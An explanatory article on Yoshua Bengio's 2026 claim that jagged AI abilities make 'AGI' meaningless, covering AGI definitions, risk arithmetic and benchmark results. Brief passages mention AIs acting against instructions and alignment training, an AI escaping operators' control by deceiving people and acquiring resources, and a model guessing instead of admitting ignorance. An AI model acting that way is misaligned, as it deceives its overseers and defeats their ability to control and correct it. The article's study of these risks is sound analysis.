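# Yoshua Bengio's February 2026 argument that uneven AI abilities make "AGI" meaningless

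## What Bengio said in New Delhi, and the terms it uses

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the public and the media should let go of the idea of an "AGI moment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, such as writing, analysis or programming. Researchers have no agreed definition or test for it. An AGI moment would be a single, recognisable point at which AI reaches that level. Bengio objected that present systems are jagged, meaning they do some hard tasks very well but do badly at others that people find easy. Such a system may already be dangerous in one skill while still weak in another, so Bengio wanted scientists to evaluate each ability separately.

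Bengio made the remark during a panel on the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and which surveys the scientific evidence. He spoke alongside Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former White House science official; and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated. The fullest record is the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

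Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

### The question and the answer

When asked earlier that morning what had changed most since 2025, Bengio picked the growing autonomy of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, often without a person checking each step. Bengio pointed out that a chatbot user reads the answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access its user has given it. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and he found the early signs "a bit concerning".

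Beaumont then spoke about the institute's main concerns, above all cybersecurity. Tiedrich came back to Bengio, who had mentioned the jagged performance of general-purpose models in an introductory talk, and asked whether evaluators should think about things differently if such a model is good at some tasks and not at others.

General-purpose AI means a model that can attempt many kinds of task, whatever its skill at each. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. The term is easy to confuse with AGI, in which "general" refers to the range of tasks a system can do as well as a person can. Everyday chatbots are general-purpose AI, and Tiedrich was asking what to do about the gap between general-purpose AI and AGI.

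Bengio said yes, and added that the public and the media need to "escape this vision of an AGI moment". His reason was that if abilities stay jagged, "we could well be in a world where AI already has dangerous capabilities", some of them dual-use (usable for both help and harm), while it remains really weak at other skills. He was describing a present danger, but his argument depends on the unevenness lasting, which he assumed on the panel and did not defend.

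Bengio then said that what matters in such a world is very careful scientific evaluation of risk and capability, one ability at a time. He added "intention", which he felt he had neglected in his presentation. Researchers are seeing AIs with goals that people would not want them to have, he said, and AIs that act against their instructions and against their alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave as people intend. The usual technical term for this is propensity, which means what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. This adds a good deal to an evaluator's job. Scoring each skill would not be enough, because two systems with equal skill at breaking into computers can differ in how readily they use it.

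He then made the remark that became the headline. A few years ago, he said, thinking about AGI as reaching human level was perhaps "a reasonable abstraction", but "now it's kind of meaningless", because there will be systems that are extremely stupid in some ways and already dangerous in the wrong hands in others. He did not spell out his reasoning, but it seems to be that "human level" works as shorthand only while a system's abilities rise more or less together. When they rise unevenly, a person who hears that AI has or has not reached human level learns little about whether it can write malicious code. He therefore asked people who discuss risk to be more technical and more precise. He applied the same thought to commerce, where a business that wants to deploy AI needs to know whether it will be good at the intended job.

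In the rest of his answer, Bengio discussed scientific rigour, which he treated as a separate matter. He said scientists who write for policymakers should claim only what they are totally sure of, and should work in groups so that colleagues can catch one another's biases. By that standard his AGI remark is an opinion, and he presented it as one, starting with "I think" and then hedging with "maybe" and "kind of".

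Bengio did not say in his answer that AI is weak, or that human-level AI is impossible or even distant. He made no forecast about human-level AI. He was no calmer about the technology afterwards, as the title of a November CBS News interview shows, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

### The transcript and the press

Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reported the remark rather differently the next day. It opens by reporting Bengio's view that it would be better to forget AGI "as the next big thing" if systems stayed jagged. That wording is the reporter's paraphrase. Nothing like it is in the transcript, and it turns a complaint about a concept into a prediction about which technology will arrive. The article's direct quotations also differ from the transcript.

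| Subject | Session transcript | Press report of 21 February |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI moment | "the general public and the media needs to escape this vision" | "We can escape this vision of an AGI moment" |
| AGI a few years ago | "a reasonable abstraction" | "exciting to think of" |
| AGI now | "kind of meaningless" | "meaningless" |
| Coming systems | "already dangerous in the wrong hands in some other ways" | "dangerous in the wrong hands" |

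The change from "needs to" to "can" is the most misleading because Rediff also moved a sentence break. In the transcript, the words about AI continuing to have jagged capabilities open a new sentence, which ends in a warning. Rediff attached them to the previous sentence, so its readers learn that "we" can escape the AGI moment if AI stays jagged, which sounds like good news. The next quotation includes the warning, with the word "already", but there it looks like a second topic instead of the reason for the first point.

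The transcript is also flawed, and looks like the output of speech-recognition software. It begins in the middle of a sentence, turns Bengio's first name into "Yashua" and what must be "agentic AI" into "genetic AI", and runs one of Tiedrich's questions into an answer of Beaumont's. In the passage that matters here, the evaluation Bengio asked for appears as "per scale per ability", where "scale" is probably a mishearing of "skill". A second press account of the panel, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (2026), supports that reading, because it has Bengio asking for an assessment of capability and intent "skill by skill". It also has him cautioning against framing the issue as a single future AGI moment, which agrees with the transcript's "needs to escape" and is hard to reconcile with "we can escape".

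### The International AI Safety Report

The panel discussed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Its publishers released it on 3 February, more than two weeks before the panel (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The series goes back to the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where governments asked for a shared base of evidence. The UK government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of an advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

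The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Bengio. His verdict on AGI was likewise his own and not a finding of 100 experts. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks", and they do not suggest that the term has stopped being useful.

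Jaggedness, by contrast, is one of their main findings about what AI can do. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils, a gold-medal result. Leading systems also wrote working code, made photorealistic images and answered graduate-level science questions. Yet systems at the time had trouble counting the objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space. Irrelevant information in a maths problem could significantly lower their accuracy. Agents lost track of long jobs after a basic error, and a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task.

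Bengio and colleagues extend the word to languages and cultures. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. This stretches the term somewhat. A question about Ethiopian customs is no harder in itself than one about American customs, and the writers trace the gap to training data that comes mostly from Western sources. Miscounting the objects in a photograph is a stranger failure, because almost anyone who can follow an Olympiad proof can also count.

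The evidence behind these examples is from before December 2025, and some of it is out of date. Bengio and colleagues list several things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving maths problems that require novel insight, independently carrying out projects that last several days, and doing useful household work with robots. The claim about maths no longer holds, and the one about long projects is becoming less true. AI abilities can still be uneven even though the list has changed. Bengio and colleagues were more generally concerned about an "evaluation gap", in which test results fail to predict performance in real use. They also found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations.

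### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, traced the history of the phrase "jagged intelligence" in *Phrase* (2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. He reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it in a post on 25 July 2024 for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best language models could solve complex maths problems but still struggled with very simple ones. Karpathy's example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, replied that he and his co-authors had written about a "jagged frontier" the year before, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

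Mollick's September 2023 paper reports an experiment with management consultants. Its "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks beyond its ability. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that two tasks that look equally hard to a worker may lie on opposite sides of that boundary, with no obvious signal to tell them apart. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that a person's skill at one task can often predict their ability at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of current AI. For example, a good human translator can probably write a decent letter, but whether a machine that translates well can do so needs checking.

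By February 2026 the word "jagged" was common enough for others to use it at the same summit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of jagged intelligence as something that AI systems have yet to overcome (Asianet Newsable, 2026). *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, called the obsession with AGI overhyped. Bengio's use of "jagged" is broader than Karpathy's. Karpathy was struck by failures at easy problems, but Bengio's warning doesn't depend on them. It applies to any system that is dangerous at one thing but falls short of people at enough others that nobody would call it AGI.

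## What AGI means, and whether the argument against it holds

Whether a system falls short of AGI depends on the definition used. The term goes back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for machines that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could do almost any military or industrial job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues summarize Legg's version as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, then ask which tasks and which people. Most later definitions are attempts to answer those two questions.

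### Work, skill and learning

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could count as AGI while failing at a large minority of jobs. Morris and colleagues object to economic value as a criterion because some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They add that a system produces economic value only once someone puts it to work, which law or custom may prevent even when the system is capable.

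Their own scheme, written for Google DeepMind, grades systems on two scales. One is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance:

- "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- "Expert" and "Exceptional" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults.
- "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

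The grades above Emerging compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English is judged against that of fluent writers. "Competent AGI", the grade closest to most older ideas of AGI, means reaching the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", with Competent performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. They did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high.

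In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", rather than its skill at those tasks. The measure takes into account what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. If two programs play chess equally well, the one that learned from fewer games is more intelligent. With unlimited training data, a developer can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has very little intelligence in Chollet's sense. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, made a similar point in September 2026, telling the journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the entire internet. This may well be a better account of intelligence, but it doesn't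 help much in assessing present danger, because a system that can break into computers is dangerous however much data it needed to learn how.

### Ten abilities and a total

The most detailed definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is an AI that equals or beats a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the model from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, which groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

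Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests for machines. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system that passes everything scores 100%, which they count as AGI. They described the tasks and gave examples rather than publishing a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and left graders free to use the best tests available at the time. In one reasoning example, a shopper picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside, and the system must say whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould. In a memory example, the system must name someone it met yesterday.

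They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Both are now old, so the scores are of historical interest.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
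| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
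| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, although three of the ten scores did not change. Neither model could store new memories. On retrieval, both scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, products built on such models can look more rounded than this because developers use workarounds, called "capability contortions" in the paper. Developers compensate for missing memory by feeding the model very long documents each time, and for unreliable recall by attaching a search engine.

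The paper admits that weighting the domains equally is a choice. A tenth of the score goes to speed, which includes drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Without the speed domain, GPT-5 would have scored 60%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, credits this one with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by testing only its strengths. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to prompts is enough to count as AGI.

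*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), scores each ability separately and gives no total. It divides cognition into its own set of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty. These scores make up the system's capability profile. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties do not exist yet.

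### Bengio's name on the paper

Yoshua Bengio is the last of 33 authors on *A Definition of AGI*. Four months after the paper appeared, he called AGI "kind of meaningless" in New Delhi. Whether he was rejecting the paper's definition depends on what he meant by "meaningless".

Bengio could have meant that nobody has defined the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes a critic, Mueller, who seems to hold a similar view and calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Or he could have meant that nobody can measure it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives that claim some support, since it lists proposed tests from Turing's imitation game onwards and concludes that none is generally accepted. Or he could have meant that, even if AGI can be defined and measured, knowing whether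 AI has reached it tells people little about how dangerous AI is.

Bengio's words fit this last reading best. He accepted that AGI had been a reasonable abstraction a few years ago. Definitions were no clearer then and tests were no better, so neither can explain why he now objects to the term. He pointed to changes in the systems and their dangers, and asked for precision "in talking about the risk". His complaint goes beyond risk only in an aside about business.

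Read this way, the remark is consistent with most of the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. They also define several kinds of "strategically relevant" AI that can arrive before or after AGI. The first two on their list are "Pandemic AI", which can engineer new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack critical infrastructure.

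The paper is still in some tension with Bengio's argument. It opens by suggesting that AGI may become the most significant technology in history and warns against assuming that intelligence is "too jagged to be understood systematically". It treats jaggedness as a reason to measure AGI better, whereas Bengio took it as a reason to talk about something else. But he is one of 33 authors, so the paper is weak evidence of what he thinks should be emphasized.

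### The argument written out

Bengio gave his reasoning in a few spoken sentences. In full it would go something like this:

1. AI systems are much better at some abilities than at others, and will remain so.
2. Such a system can be dangerous in one ability while it is weak in others.
3. A system is AGI only if it matches people in nearly all abilities.
4. So a system can be dangerous without being AGI.
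5. In a discussion of risk, people ask about AGI because they want to know whether AI is dangerous.
6. So they are asking the wrong question, and should ask about each ability separately.

Bengio's argument is conditional on AI abilities staying uneven, which is a forecast. He could have assumed only that they will stay uneven until some system becomes dangerous. If they level out after that, his warning will still have been right up to then.

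An uneven system can be dangerous, but unevenness alone doesn't make it so. For example, a model might be excellent at poetry and very bad at chemistry. The order in which systems acquire skills therefore matters, as Morris and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Their example of a dangerous combination was strong knowledge of chemical engineering acquired before strong ethical reasoning.

Not everyone accepts that AGI means matching people at nearly everything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", since even the first large language models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By that definition, AGI arrived years ago in systems that could barely write a coherent paragraph. Bengio's argument would then need rewording, because a system could be AGI and fairly harmless, but the label would be no better as a guide to danger.

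Some investors and philosophers ask about AGI for reasons other than risk, and "meaningless" is too strong a word for their purposes.

A numerical example supports the argument's last step. Suppose evaluators score ten abilities from 0 to 100. System A scores 57 on all of them, while System B scores 100 on five and 14 on the other five. Both average 57, the same as GPT-5's total. Now suppose one of B's strong abilities becomes dangerous at 90. Only B has crossed that threshold, but anyone who sees just the averages will think the two systems are equally far from AGI and equally safe.

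An average score below 9 across the ten abilities rules the danger out, an average of 99 or more guarantees it, and any average in between could belong to either a dangerous or a harmless system. For example, a system that scores 90 on the dangerous ability and 0 on everything else averages 9, while a system that scores 89 on the dangerous ability and 100 on everything else averages 98.9. Using the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, doesn't help. It penalises low scores, so it leaves A at 57 but drops B to about 37, and B, the dangerous system, now looks further from AGI than A.

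The same arithmetic shows where Bengio went too far, because a score near the maximum is informative even though a middling one isn't. If a system matched skilled people at nearly everything, it would be reasonable to assume that it could do some harmful things well. How reasonable depends on who the system is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, who usually can't design a virus or break into a power station, so even 100% on their test wouldn't show whether a system could do either. The Google DeepMind levels use skilled adults, some of whom can do these things, so matching them would be stronger evidence that a system could too.

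The example shows that an average can mislead, but not how often it does. If the abilities of real systems mostly rise together, the average will be a fair guide to each of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many AI abilities to be closely tied to the amount of computing used in training. None of their ten abilities is in itself a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause serious harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. Mathematics and working memory contribute to such capabilities, but someone who wants to know whether a system can exploit software flaws has to test that directly. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that their own framework is not a substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually do. They also treat propensities as a separate subject for evaluation.

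### One weak link

A harder objection is that serious harm usually takes several abilities. Someone attacking a power grid has to get into the network, avoid detection and understand the equipment, among other things, and failing at any of these may end the attack.

Suppose a plan has five steps that must all succeed, and an AI system has a 95% chance at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8%, chance of working. On this view, uneven abilities protect people because one weakness can make a whole plan fail, and people should watch for AGI because it would be the point at which the last such weaknesses disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues lend the objection some support when they compare a mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components".

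The reply is that Bengio's phrase "in the wrong hands" implies a person using the AI. If that person can do the fifth step reliably, the chance of success rises to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. If the person succeeds at that step only nine times in ten, the overall chance is still about 73%.

The change is larger for the person. Someone with a 95% chance of completing the fifth step, but only a 10% chance at each of the other four, would succeed alone about once in 10,000 attempts. With the AI system doing those four steps, the person would succeed 77% of the time. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In this example the AI provides very large uplift, even though it would almost certainly fail by itself.

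Besides using a helper, a system can get past a weak step by trying again, if failures are easy to notice and waste little time or material. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 10% success rate give a 65% chance that at least one works, which raises the whole plan's chance of success to about 53%. Retrying is plausible for software but much less so for laboratory work, where a failed attempt can use up weeks and scarce materials. Developers can also compensate for a weakness with outside tools, as they already do for memory.

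The objection holds in some cases, because a weak link protects people when very few of them can supply the missing step and the AI can't keep retrying it. To check this, an evaluator has to find out which step is weak and who could do it instead. The evaluator can't get either fact from a general score, and so needs the ability-by-ability testing that Bengio asked for.

At the same New Delhi panel, Adam Beaumont described cyberattacks in a way that is consistent with this. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said that AI could assist at many stages of an operation, but that his institute was not yet seeing fully autonomous attacks. He was most concerned about these skills being combined with more autonomy, which would remove the need for a human partner.

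### Where breadth matters

Some dangers involve no human partner. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and stayed free would have to plan, remember, deceive people, obtain money and computing power, and cope with surprises. It might trick or pay someone to help, but it couldn't count on a willing accomplice. For these dangers, the 8% figure is more relevant than the 81%, and knowing how broad a system's abilities are helps in judging the risk. Breadth also matters for mass unemployment, because an employer whose AI system does half the tasks in a job still needs someone for the other half.

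Morris and colleagues expect most risks below the Expert level to come from what people do with AI, including misuse. They link job displacement to Expert AGI, and they link the levels above it to extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal. Burnell and colleagues give a reason to expect breadth to matter: a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

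This is a good objection to the strongest version of Bengio's claim. If he meant that general measures are no help in assessing any risk, he was wrong. But the objection gives little reason to measure AGI in particular. Escaping control takes many abilities but not all of them, and presumably doesn't require a sense of rhythm, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A profile of the relevant abilities would give better warning than a total that weights auditory processing the same as reasoning.

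People also decide how much autonomy to give a system, and they may give it a lot before it is broadly capable. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous personal assistants to become workable only at the Exceptional level or above. In February 2026, Bengio was already worried about people giving passwords and internet access to agents he considered too unreliable to have them.

Jobs also depend on more than ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a general technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and gives rise to further inventions.

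### A poor milestone, or one already passed

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan said before Bengio that people should stop waiting for AGI, in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025). They wrote it after the release of OpenAI's o3 model had renewed the argument about whether AGI had arrived. If AGI is such a momentous milestone, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it? They conclude that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre to which both belong, summarises their own view that the effects of AI will depend on its slow spread through society.

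Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Bengio that there will be no AGI moment, but for nearly the opposite reason. They expect large effects to come gradually, and say in their subtitle that no "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts. Bengio fears that dangerous abilities may already be here. His proposal to test each ability makes most sense if the danger rises sharply when particular abilities reach certain levels, and someone who accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's whole argument has less reason to look for those levels.

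In a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead ask what AI researchers should aim for. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", or relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They also list eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by generality, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its results surprise people.

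They think a contested word can still be useful, since disagreements about words like "privacy" and "fairness" reveal real differences in values. But they object to making AGI the single goal of a whole field, and would replace it with many specific goals. Bengio wanted the same specificity for a narrower purpose, the discussion of risk.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego defended the concept of AGI in *Nature* in early 2026 and claimed that it has already arrived. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They reject other requirements as excessive. They see no reason to expect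 a machine to be free of error or able to do every cognitive task, since no individual person is. They also argue that a body isn't essential, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that inventing facts doesn't disqualify a model, because people have false memories.

They also sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which are beyond nearly all people. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and concluded that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

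Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, objects that the known mechanism by which language models generate text explains their behaviour without any need to infer understanding. This objection is relevant to whether models have minds, but it has little bearing on danger, since malicious code works however its author produced it. Bergen also disputes the premise, telling Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems. Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes the more damaging point that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Tests measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, whereas the term "AGI" originally referred to general ability.

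Marcus is also one of Bengio's co-authors on *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57% months before Chen and colleagues declared that AGI had been reached. The two groups disagree because they use different tests, not because models improved in those months. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model is as capable as some individual person, and they allow gaps in its abilities because every person has some. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues lower a model's score for such gaps, so a model that can't store new memories gets zero for that ability.

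Chen and colleagues therefore have an answer to anyone who thinks jaggedness proves AI is not yet AGI, but their answer doesn't refute Bengio's argument about risk. If they are right, several language models with different strengths and safeguards already qualify as AGI, and a security official couldn't tell from the label which of them could help an attacker.

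## What benchmark results show about uneven ability

Bengio's argument depends on AI abilities being uneven. The examples of unevenness in the safety report he chairs came from 2025 models, and developers have released several generations since. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is useful for checking whether the unevenness has lasted, because OpenAI published its scores on about 40 tests and outside groups have also examined it.

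### GPT-6 Astra's scores

The results below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement.

| Test | What the system has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Carry out scientific research workflows | 64.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional tasks from many occupations | 59.3% |
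| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions from many academic fields | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Run business processes across workplace software | 41.4% |

Astra got nearly full marks for research mathematics and less than half marks for routine office work, but these scores exaggerate how uneven its abilities are, because percentages on different tests are not on one scale. FrontierMath answers are either right or wrong, whereas the OSWorld figure includes credit for tasks that Astra only partly finished. Test designers also choose how hard to make their questions. For example, OpenAI tested Astra several times on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws. Those scores span 61 points within roughly one skill, which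 is more than the 56-point gap between Astra's mathematics and its business automation.

A low score may also mean only that a test is new. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and that the company's Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. The improvement took only months, so the first score was not a sign of a lasting weakness in mathematics.

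Comparing successive models on the same test is safer. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1%. On LifeSciBench, a test of life-science work, it scored 60.3%, up from 59.9%, although the score could have risen much further unless many of the test's questions are faulty. These comparisons are better evidence of unevenness than the table, and they show that a new model can be far more capable than the last one at some work without being any better at other work.

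### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Astra has two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the well-known test ARC-AGI-3. The test grew out of François Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. It puts a system into an abstract turn-based game without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on both whether it wins and how many actions it needs.

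The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the harness supplies it again. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

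With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra could evidently work out the games with either setup, but it often lost what it had learned when it had only its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the adapter as one of their "contortions", a workaround for missing memory. ARC Prize likewise believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people who use Astra get the model together with OpenAI's software, so the higher score better reflects what they can do with it. OpenAI reports only the 99.9%, next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and explains in a footnote that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness.

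ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games. It doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. But slow learning in unfamiliar settings was one of the most frequently cited weaknesses of AI, and Astra with the adapter doesn't show it in these games.

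### The models of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares the two. GPT-6.2 Astra is five points above GPT-6 Astra on a general index and second only to Fable 5.2. It leads in scientific research workflows and in building interactive 3D scenes. On the company's index of coding agents, it made no progress, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

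Other testers have found the same weakness in software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's scale but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad" at software engineering, meaning worse than other leading models, all of which program very well. These groups used different tests, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test.

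GPT-6.2 Astra also recalls more facts than any model except Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis, but when it lacks an answer, it guesses 59% of the time instead of saying so. For a person, saying "I don't know" is much easier than learning an encyclopaedia, so this is jaggedness in Karpathy's original sense, a failure at something easy alongside success at something hard.

### Long tasks and judgment

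METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures models' ability in working time rather than percentages. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts.

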